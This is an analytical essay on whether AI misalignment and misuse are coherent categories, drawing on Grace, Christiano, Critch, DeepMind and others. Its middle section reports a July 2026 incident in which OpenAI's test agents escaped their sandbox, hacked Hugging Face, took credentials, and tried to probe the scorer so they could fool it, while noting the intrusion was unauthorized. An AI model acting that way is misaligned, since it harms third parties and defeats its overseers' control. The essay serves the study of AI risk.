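# Is the Line Between AI Misalignment and AI Misuse Coherent?

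## What the two words mean, and a case that fits both

People who work on AI risk often classify possible disasters by whose aims are behind them. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI, for instance by getting a chatbot's help to make a poison. Misalignment is when an AI pursues something that the people it answers to did not want. A third category, accident, covers harm that was caused by error and that nobody in charge wanted. The categories matter in practice because developers respond to them differently. They fight misuse mainly by limiting who may use a system and what it will help with, and misalignment by trying to change what the system pursues or by containing it.

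Several writers on AI risk, including Katja Grace, Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Richard Ngo, think that this division, or the related one between accident and misuse, misdescribes the most likely disasters. Its defenders reply that the safeguards needed depend on who or what is responsible for the harm. Some of the disagreement arises because authors define the terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines misalignment relative to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. An AI could easily be aligned with one of those groups and misaligned with another.

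### Bob's purchase

*Misalignment and misuse*, a short post by Grace (2020), illustrates the difficulty with a single story. It defines misuse as a case where the people involved wanted the bad outcome, and misalignment as one where the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, those in power did not want the outcome, but it happened anyway because of an error. An AI "wants" a result in the sense that its behaviour steers towards it, which implies no feelings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, treats both consciousness and hostility as unnecessary to the danger.

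Bob runs a business and is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with it and struggle without it, a difference that will change his life. Such systems are profitable for many companies, but in the long run they gather resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that if businesses keep buying them, AI will be running everything within a few centuries. Grace thinks he probably doesn't hesitate, any more than companies hesitate to run petrol vehicles when the people in charge sincerely expect a climate catastrophe centuries from now. Eventually the systems put all the universe's resources into many thriving twenty-first-century businesses, which makes the future worthless.

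This outcome satisfies the AI systems' values, so it looks like misalignment. But it came about only because people like Bob chose it, and Bob preferred it to a long and glorious human future in which his business did less well. To Grace, that sounds like misuse. The makers of the technology, or the legislators, may also have left the decision to Bob by mistake, which would make the result an accident on their part. Grace concludes that outcomes result from many interacting choices driven by different values, so it may not make sense to trace them to one party. Bob and the AI "chose it together", at the expense of the rest of the world, and she considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

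When Bob buys, he only *suspects* that a takeover will happen if present trends continue. By the time Grace calls the purchase misuse, people like Bob "chose it knowingly (let's say)". The "let's say" marks the change from suspecting to knowing as an assumption, but the misuse label depends heavily on that change.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

Whether Bob's AI is misaligned depends on what alignment means. Much of the later literature starts from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, calls an AI aligned with an operator H, the person it acts for, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he gave this property a more specific name, intent alignment.

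The important word is "trying". Suppose the AI buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants and was wrong about what that was. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so learning everything about H would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Joe Carlsmith draws the same boundary in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). If an AI blunders while trying to make money on the stock market, its behaviour is unintended, but Carlsmith does not call it misaligned because the fault is in its competence, not its objectives.

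Christiano's definition also doesn't depend on whether H's wishes are good. He separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what the right thing is. An AI can therefore be perfectly aligned with a bad operator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a fully aligned and very powerful AI would work towards bad outcomes whenever the people it served had malicious or thoughtless goals. They add that catastrophic misuse seems to need a good deal of alignment, since nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that won't follow it.

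Whether the AI is trying to serve its operator is a separate question from whether the operator's aims deserve serving. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other, which suggests that some disasters will involve failures on both counts.

It also makes Bob's AI harder to classify than Grace suggests. The system's goal, at least nominally, is for certain businesses to succeed, and while Bob is alive that may be close to what he wants too. Grace calls its values misaligned. But in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a post on how competition among many parties could end in human extinction, Critch (2021) cites her story as an example of short-sighted use of AI systems that he calls *aligned* because "they do what their users want them to do". He then quotes the passage in which Grace says that the AI had to be misaligned.

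Critch describes what the systems do, and Grace describes what they are trying to achieve. Christiano's test favors Grace's description because it judges an AI by its motive. The shopper who bought apples passes the test because it was trying to get the right fruit. Bob's AI fails because its motive is wrong, even though it delivers the results he wants for decades. But a reader who prefers Critch's description would not call the case misalignment at all, and would see only human short-sightedness.

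Part of the trouble is that these definitions compare the AI's goals with those of different people. Grace's definition mentions the AI's creators, while Christiano's mentions its operator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the choice as a variable. They call the group whose goals the AI is supposed to share the "alignment target". If the target is Bob alone, an aligned AI may frustrate everyone else's goals without limit. If the target is every being whose interests count morally, and that includes people not yet born, then an AI that turns the universe into storefronts is misaligned, and Bob could not have used an aligned one to do that.

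The difference between creator and operator also matters to Grace's argument. Both labels can fit the same outcome because Bob bought the system and someone else built it. If he had built it himself and truly wanted the result, a human creator would have wanted it, and by Grace's wording it would no longer be misalignment.

### Four versions of the story

What Bob foresees and what the AI is after can vary independently. Suppose that the future ends equally badly in each version, and that an AI with "aims of its own" pursues something other than serving Bob. Grace's definitions then give these results:

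| | The AI has aims of its own | The AI only tries to serve Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob foresees the outcome** | Misalignment; also misuse, if accepting a foreseen result counts as wanting it (Grace's case) | Misuse, on the same condition; otherwise perhaps no label |
| **Bob does not foresee it** | Misalignment; also accident, if an error let it happen | Accident, if there was an error; otherwise no label |

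If legislators or the AI's makers made a mistake, "accident" can also apply to any of the four, because Grace's definition refers to those in power and not to Bob.

If the AI has its own aims and Bob suspects nothing, this is a clear case of misalignment. It could also be called an accident, because somebody probably made an error in building or approving the AI. One commenter on Grace's post took "accident" to mean only that the operator did not want the harm, which would make misalignment a kind of accident.

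Grace's definitions don't cover every case involving an obedient AI. No AI wanted the outcome, so it isn't misalignment. If Bob foresaw the result, whether it was misuse depends on whether he "wanted" it. If he didn't foresee it, whether it was an accident depends on whether anyone erred. But if the system worked as designed, Bob had no reason to worry, and the legislators acted sensibly on what they knew, then nobody wanted the disaster, nobody made a mistake, and none of Grace's three words applies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* covers this case by defining "accidental" as unintended harm, which includes harm from a system that carries out its task effectively but produces results its designers hoped to avoid. Under that definition, "accident" no longer implies that there was an error to correct.

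### Foreseeing a harm and wanting it

Bob never aimed to end human control, and he would have lost nothing had the worthless future never arrived. If the AI systems had all broken down harmlessly two centuries after his death, he would still have had his thriving business and no cause for disappointment. By contrast, a poisoner who used an AI to make the poison would have failed if the victim survived, because the death was part of the aim.

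However, people usually hold someone responsible for a harm that he plainly saw coming. A factory owner who pours waste into a river, knowing that it will sicken the town downstream, cannot excuse himself by saying that he only wanted cheap disposal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take a similarly broad view of misuse. They think it arises in most scenarios where an AI pursues some people's goals and gives no weight to anyone else's interests. Bob's case would count as misuse on that reading, even without malice.

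The word "intention" is loose enough to support both answers. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists four things it may refer to: an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Bob's instruction and goal were both to improve his business, so in those senses he did not intend the takeover. It might count as an expected consequence, depending on how strong his suspicion was. It counts as an endorsed outcome only if Grace is right that Bob preferred it to the alternative. There may also be no fact about what Bob intended. Carlsmith observes that designers' intentions can fail to cover a situation, and asks whether anyone intended a robot to react in a particular way to an asteroid impact. Bob may likewise have had no intentions about the twenty-fifth century.

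Großmann proposes fixing the relevant intention in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what a person could have known at the time. Otherwise almost any bad result can later be called "unintended". Doing so also helps avoid the opposite error here, since hindsight makes the result look more deliberate than it was. On the day of the purchase, Bob had only a suspicion about a distant and conditional event, much less than the factory owner had.

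The claim that Bob liked the ruined future more has a further problem. As another commenter pointed out, Bob never had the power to choose between the two futures. If he declines, his competitors buy the AI anyway, so he can only choose between a takeover in which his business does well and one in which it does badly. He might gladly sign a contract banning such systems if he knew that everyone else would sign. We can therefore infer little from his purchase about which future he prefers for humanity.

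People do seem to reason this way. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano said that those who deploy AI already reason openly that they control and understand the systems poorly and that something may go wrong, but that others are developing the technology more recklessly. He also thought that a fair number of people might accept a risk of AI takeover in the tens of percent. Bob is therefore a believable character, but he is more reckless or resigned than intent on harm. If misuse means deliberate harm, the label fits Grace's own case rather badly.

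### Two labels on one disaster

Even if Bob does count as a misuser, so that both labels fit, the distinction between misuse and misalignment can still be coherent. Drunk driving and brake failure can both contribute to a crash, and nobody infers from this that they are confused ideas. The distinction would be incoherent if applying it led to contradictions, or if nobody could describe misuse and misalignment separately. But the poisoner with an obedient chatbot involves only misuse, and an AI that pursues its own ends without Bob's knowledge involves only misalignment.

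Grace's conclusion relies on the distinction between misuse and misalignment. She writes that the choice "needed both Bob to be a misuser and the AI to be ...", which would be an empty remark if the two conditions were the same. She doesn't call the concepts incoherent, only "less helpful" for thinking about specific scenarios. Her story instead challenges the habit of assigning every disaster to exactly one category. Someone who added the chance of a misuse catastrophe to the chance of a misalignment catastrophe would count Bob's case twice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids this by stating that its categories of risk overlap, and it still holds that misuse and misalignment are "distinguishable mechanisms, although they can coexist".

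A reader's comment on the post used the overlap to defend the categories. The reader argued that the story would go well if we solved either what people normally call misalignment or what they normally call misuse, so both terms still name something worth fixing. This follows from Grace's premise that the disaster needed both conditions. It is harder to say what solving misuse would involve, though. Bob asks for help with his business, which no filter for dangerous requests would stop, and the people who will suffer are centuries away. Preventing his "misuse" would require forbidding an ordinary and profitable purchase.

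Another commenter doubted the half of the claim about misalignment, arguing that if intent alignment were solved, Bob could still buy the system and would probably be keener to, since it would now really be trying to help him. Someone replied that an aligned AI would ultimately give Bob control of its resources, and that the future would not be worthless even if every human deployed one. Grace's story can't be used to settle this disagreement, because its AI systems have their own aims from the start. The commenter's objection works only if obedient systems, each serving its owner, could together still ruin the future.

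## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and how the main risk frameworks would classify it

Grace could stipulate what Bob suspected and what his AI was trying to achieve, but in a real incident somebody has to establish both from records, and the right label may change as more records come in. This happened in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

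### What happened

Hugging Face gave the first account of the break-in in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system but did not know which model had powered it. It guessed that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one that anybody could download. It wrote of an "attacker" and reported the matter to law enforcement. On the evidence available that week, the break-in looked like misuse by an unknown person.

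On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own. It had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model must exploit a weakness in a given program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's technical report says the company runs such tests to find out what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs on release, so it had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions. The models were supposed to work in isolation, without free access to the internet, but they got around those controls and reached it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did the rest.

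Much of the trouble began with tasks that seemed to have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents (copies of a model, each working on a task with software tools) discussed on a message board they had improvised. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study risks from advanced AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

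Wijk and colleagues found that stealing the answers, the motive given in early accounts, only partly explained the break-in. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Among 100 agents that joined at the peak, around 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, apparently so that they could fool it, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

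The models write out their reasoning before they act, which leaves a record of what they thought they were doing. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. A few agents refused to take part, and one described the intrusion as clearly unethical.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

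Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to sort such cases by intent. It distinguishes four areas of risk. In misuse, a user intentionally instructs an AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without realizing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs repair. A harm is structural if it arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

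By these definitions the break-in was misalignment. It can't have been misuse, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user, and its staff asked for hacking only of the test programs, not of Hugging Face.

Whether the break-in was misalignment or a mistake depends on whether the AI caused harm "knowingly", a word Shah and colleagues interpret broadly. They count an AI as knowing if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, because the AI could in principle predict such harm. If the reason lies in circumstances the AI had no access to, the harm is a mistake, as when an AI tells a joke about death to a user who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral. The break-in meets this broad standard because OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced it. It also meets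 a much stricter standard, because agents wrote down that Hugging Face lay outside their task.

The incident fails DeepMind's test for structural risk, though there is also a case for calling it structural. Hundreds of agents encouraged one another, and one that had hesitated to run unauthorized code went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board. No agent could have done all this alone. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, so changing that one system's alignment would have removed most of the attackers. One system's safety controls might also have been enough. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is judging its own product in hindsight, but the agents did discuss their plans quite openly in the text that such a monitor reads.

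DeepMind's scheme has no obvious place for the errors of OpenAI's staff, because its "mistakes" category covers mistakes made by the AI. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Under DeepMind's four areas, that decision can be classified only as a missing safeguard against a misaligned model, and the scheme has no terms for studying why people made it.

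### Three other ways of sorting it

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, lists four sources of catastrophe and the type of cause behind each: malicious use (intentional), AI races (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI).

Three of these sources of risk fit the break-in. The chapter on rogue AIs covers "proxy gaming", in which an AI pursues a flawed measure of success to an extreme, and the agents' pursuit of a passing score is a good example. Organizational risks cover accidents at companies with a weak safety culture or poor security, and the evidence for these comes largely from OpenAI itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that it missed several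 warnings and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the board was. The evidence for a race is weaker. The writer Cal Newport cites Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had adopted more aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic, despite a warning that a hacking incident might follow. If that is accurate, competition also contributed.

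DeepMind's scheme gives one main answer and the Center for AI Safety's gives three. These answers are compatible because the schemes use different criteria. Shah and colleagues classify a case by which party acted against the developer's intent, and here only the agents did. Hendrycks and colleagues classify it by what contributed to the harm, and harms usually have several causes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The break-in belongs under malfunctions, which include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control over an AI. This category therefore covers both the agent that unknowingly overloads a power line and the agents that attacked Hugging Face while noting that they had no permission. DeepMind separates the two cases because they call for different solutions. Better information and testing would help with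 the power line, but the agents at Hugging Face didn't lack information. An advantage of the report's broader category is that people can apply it without first settling what an AI knew.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from published frameworks, codes each risk separately by the entity that causes it (a human, an AI or something else), by intent, and by whether the harm comes before or after the system's deployment. A harm is coded as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, so a harm that was foreseen but not wanted still counts. When Peter Slattery and colleagues launched the repository in 2024 with 777 risks, they attributed 51% to AI systems and 34% to humans, and coded 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional. The rest fit neither category or were unclear.

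The break-in would need at least two entries in the repository. One would cover the agents' attack, which was caused by an AI, was intentional in the repository's sense, and came before deployment, at least for the research model. The other would cover the human decision to let the tests continue, which had an unintentional harmful result. Together, the entries describe the incident more completely than any one of the other labels, but they give a developer no guidance on how to respond.

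### Why sort by who has bad intent?

DeepMind's scheme is meant to help developers decide what to do, and that usefulness is the best argument for separating misuse from misalignment. Shah and colleagues group risks by "which actor, if any, has bad intent" because the measures that work against a bad user differ from those that work against a bad AI.

Against misuse, they propose to test whether a model has dangerous abilities and, if it does, to keep those abilities from people who would misuse them. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, limits risky abilities to vetted users, watches for suspicious use and protects the model's files from theft. Vetting users doesn't help if the harmful plan originates in the model. Against misalignment, they propose two lines of defence. The developer first tries to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goals, using AI to help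 people judge work they can't easily judge alone. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working against the firm, and restricts and monitors what it can do.

The Hugging Face incident supports this argument because the test that went wrong was itself partly a precaution against misuse. OpenAI wanted to know how much its models could help a hacker, and to measure that properly it removed safeguards meant to stop hackers. This was reasonable as far as malicious users were concerned, since the test had none, but something still had to restrain the model. OpenAI relied on the isolated test environment for this and did not monitor the model's written reasoning, although it already did so in much of its other work. A planner who thinks only about bad users could easily overlook the risk from the model itself.

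Hugging Face ran into another limit of safeguards against misuse when its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack. The safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use a downloadable model on its own machines. Guarding against misuse requires inferring a stranger's intent from what they type, which is a different technical problem from finding out what a model will do when it works on its own.

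Still, the two sets of measures overlap, since both of DeepMind's plans include monitoring and access restrictions. OpenAI also found that running the model with the instructions and supporting software of the public version of ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The difference hardly mattered to Hugging Face at first. It closed the security holes, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines before it knew whose agents they were, and it would have needed to do the same if a criminal gang had sent them.

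The distinction mattered more to OpenAI because it had to decide what to change. It is now training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Neither measure would have been an obvious response if a customer had wanted to break into Hugging Face.

Shah and colleagues call DeepMind's risk areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and expect many real cases to be mixtures. They imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. In such a case they advise combining the safeguards for misuse and misalignment, and they leave open whether some combinations will need their own measures. This is a sensible reply to the objection, prompted by Bob's purchase, that a disaster can be both misuse and misalignment. An incident can have both labels as long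 as each one still helps developers choose safeguards. The scheme is less helpful for structural risks, which DeepMind leaves out of its plan because they often require new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply.

### The dispute over blame

Commentators began arguing about how to label the incident within days, before most of the evidence was public. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander called it a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. He conceded that a hacking test invites hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, and that it might have botched the test environment. But he rejected the excuse that the AI was only doing what it was told, since the same is true of the AI in the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, which is told to make paperclips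 and turns the whole world into them. Alexander also asked whether the model had known it was doing wrong, which nobody outside OpenAI could yet answer.

Newport, also writing before the August reports, did not think the AI had gone rogue. He argued that a language model only produces text, and that a separate control program had turned that text into actions. In his view, such a system was built to get past restrictions and into servers. The model came up with an odd plan, as these models often do, and he thought the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness" in letting the system carry it out unsupervised. But he also wrote that the plans of language models are often "misaligned with our intentions". He and Alexander largely agree about what the system did. Newport objects to the suggestion of malice, but misalignment as Christiano or DeepMind define it doesn't require malice.

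Wijk and colleagues' findings count against Newport's claim that the system was doing what it was designed for. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness in the target program and warned that any other approach would fail. They found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and one agent wrote that the user had authorized only the target server. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and none of the agents tried to alert a human.

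This largely answers Alexander's question. Unlike the AI in Christiano's apple example, which made an honest mistake, these agents understood fairly accurately what OpenAI wanted and acted against it. However, the check on whether agents knew they were out of bounds covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the records, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. But the excerpts that OpenAI itself published contain the same kind of admission from the agents.

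A third reading comes from Klonick (2026), who accepts most of these facts but objects to how people have interpreted them. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, published in Lawfare, Klonick argues that OpenAI described its own failure of control as evidence of how powerful its models are. The company had disabled safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed an outsider to harm. Klonick thinks talk of rogue AI hides this and leads legislators to the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick would focus on independent audits of how companies test their models, mandatory reporting, security standards and liability for harm to third parties. Klonick also notes that most existing and proposed AI rules don't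 cover a company's internal use of its models.

The independent investigation can't establish whether OpenAI was negligent, because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the causes of the behaviour in training. OpenAI's own report, however, gives Klonick's argument a good deal of support. By 5 July the company knew that agents had taken over an internal service in the test environment. It took the service offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents found another way through the same service. Klonick's remark that "someone left the door open" is too strong, because the agents used flaws that nobody had known about. But when OpenAI resumed the tests, it had just seen its agents find one such flaw and had reason to expect more.

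The agents' behaviour was still misaligned. The harm to Hugging Face required both OpenAI's careless containment and a model that would break its instructions. Classifying the behaviour as misalignment does not favour a kill switch over other safeguards, though Klonick fears the rogue-AI story does. DeepMind's plan for misaligned models relies on monitoring and restricted access, which an auditor could inspect. A kill switch alone would have done little in July, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until the 20th, a week after the attack had wound down.

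## An automated economy that harms people without anyone intending it

Bob's story left open whether obedient AI systems, each serving its owner, could together ruin the future. The Hugging Face break-in can't answer that question, because the agents there disobeyed. To test it, we need a case where every system does what its owner asks and people suffer anyway.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give an older example of this pattern, the European railways of 1914. Because the timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped start and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but they ran as designed and nobody had misused them.

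Political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe think that "accident" and "misuse" draw attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who abused a technology or the system that misbehaved. They propose adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives change what people do with it. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a January 2022 post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, stresses that this is a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, and that it therefore makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. DeepMind's scheme, by contrast, makes structural risk a category with its own test.

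### The Production Web

Critch applies this kind of thinking to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, through a story called the Production Web. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, make deals fastest, and soon they can survive by trading only with each other. One of them develops a version of the software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

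People benefit at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The low prices also shield the companies from regulators, since competition law mainly protects consumer welfare and nobody can show that consumers are losing out. The companies stop using human-run banks, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies out.

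Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, engineers automate their work first and managers follow. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules then boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. In each version, automation increases and humans lose control and eventually go extinct, because competition rewards faster and cheaper production no matter who automates first.

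He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a social process that reaches the same result whichever people or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others carry on and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can walk in front. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person. Critch suspects that something similar holds for AI, so aligning or shutting down one system or company would not be enough to stop the Production Web.

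Critch wants this explanation to be used alongside explanations in terms of who did what. We could say that many agents destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part, or that competitive pressure squeezed people out. He compares the two accounts to chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. The first account suggests giving every agent a strong preference against marginalising people, and the second suggests easing the competition and finding more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. He considers both remedies arguably necessary.

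He treats labels the same way. In another of his stories, two countries automate retaliation against any perceived attack, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Critch is willing to call the war an accident, which better detectors would make less likely, but it also resulted from a policy of deterring threats with threats.

The economics of the Production Web are open to doubt. One reader who greatly admired the post complained that someone in its scenario always makes the most efficient change available, but large companies can survive for years while inefficient, and customers can turn against them.

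### A hundred obedient firms

The Production Web is also a poor test of what obedient AI would do. Critch writes that the firms' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" shaped by early training, so the firms may already be pursuing goals that no owner chose. An invented example with simple numbers avoids this problem.

Suppose an economy has 100 firms, each with an AI adviser whose only goals are those of the firm's owners. A firm that automates gains 10 but costs every firm, including itself, 0.2, perhaps because the workers it lays off buy less. Whatever the other firms do, a firm is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 better off automating than not automating, so every adviser honestly recommends it. If all 100 firms follow the advice, each gains 10 and loses 100 × 0.2 = 20, for a net loss of 10.

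If *n* firms automate, each of them ends with 10 − 0.2*n*, which stays above zero until *n* reaches 50. Early adopters therefore profit, and automation seems to work. A firm that refuses while the other 99 automate does worst, at −19.8. If all 100 automate and one then changes its mind, the other 99 improve only from −10 to −9.8, so this harm easily meets DeepMind's test for structural risk. Every AI did what its owners wanted and no firm misjudged its own interests, so none of Grace's three words covers the example.

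However, the example assumes that the firms can't make a deal. Advisers this capable ought to think of a binding agreement not to automate, or a tax of more than 9.8 on each firm that does, and either would bring all the firms back to zero.

### Where would an aligned firm turn on its owners?

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano asked at what point in the Production Web a firm run by an aligned AI would act against its shareholders. He argued that the firm would automate and trade as quickly as its rivals, but the proceeds would still go to its owners. If food and oxygen became scarce, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. An aligned chief executive would also tell the board where things were heading. In Christiano's view, a firm that stops benefiting its owners has an ordinary alignment failure.

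Critch replied that the boards would give up control themselves. Regular check-ins keep an automated chief executive close to the board's wishes, but they slow the company down. A board watching its competitors therefore tells the AI to stop checking in, even if the AI warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano was not persuaded. He wrote that a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent is an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants.

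Christiano and Critch agree that these firms end up badly aligned and that their owners tolerate it because of competition. They disagree about how much a firm loses by continuing to serve people. Christiano thinks it loses very little. He estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99% and you reinvest only 95%, your share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his case.) Critch expects firms that ignore human values to have a larger advantage early on, when it matters most.

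Another commenter sided with Christiano, arguing that a handful of governments control most of the world's economy. With honest AI advisers, these governments would learn of the danger in time and could force companies to slow down. He still thought the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks.

Christiano's objection is strong against the Production Web, in which the shareholders die along with everyone else. It also applies to the hundred firms, whose owners all lose if every firm automates and so have a reason to make a deal. But suppose each firm still gains 10 by automating, while the whole cost of 20 falls on people who own no shares. If all hundred firms automate, the owners gain 1,000 in total and everyone else loses 2,000. The owners have no financial reason to stop, and each AI has served its shareholders perfectly.

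Christiano's question concerned only shareholders, so his reply doesn't cover this case. The remedy would have to come from voters, courts or unions, from owners who care about other people, or from AI systems working for the people who lose out. Except for help from such owners, these remedies work only if the people who lose out still have some power.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people may gradually lose their influence over economies, states and cultures. According to the paper, these systems now serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people to function. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and those wages fund much of the spending that determines what firms produce. Governments need citizens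 who can pay taxes, and soldiers and police officers who will follow orders. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, which limits the damage they can do.

AI that replaces workers, officials, soldiers and writers removes this dependence. It also weakens deliberate control, because a strike has little force when the employer no longer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly.

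Losses in one area also spread to others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would replace the lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

The process could begin while people are still involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people working alone will first face competition from teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even with a person nominally in charge.

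None of this requires a misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can happen while every system meets the goals its deployer gave it. One of them has since explained that most AI is deployed by companies, governments and other institutions, not by individuals. AI that is aligned with those institutions could still leave people powerless, because the institutions are less aligned with people than they seem. The paper does use "misaligned" throughout, but to describe economies, cultures and states. It defines alignment as how well any system satisfies what humans want. By that definition, the hundred-firm economy is misaligned, although none of its AI advisers is.

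Misaligned AI could still make matters worse. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the authors admitted that the paper contains little about how the process relates to an AI takeover, and said the process interested them partly because it makes a takeover more likely.

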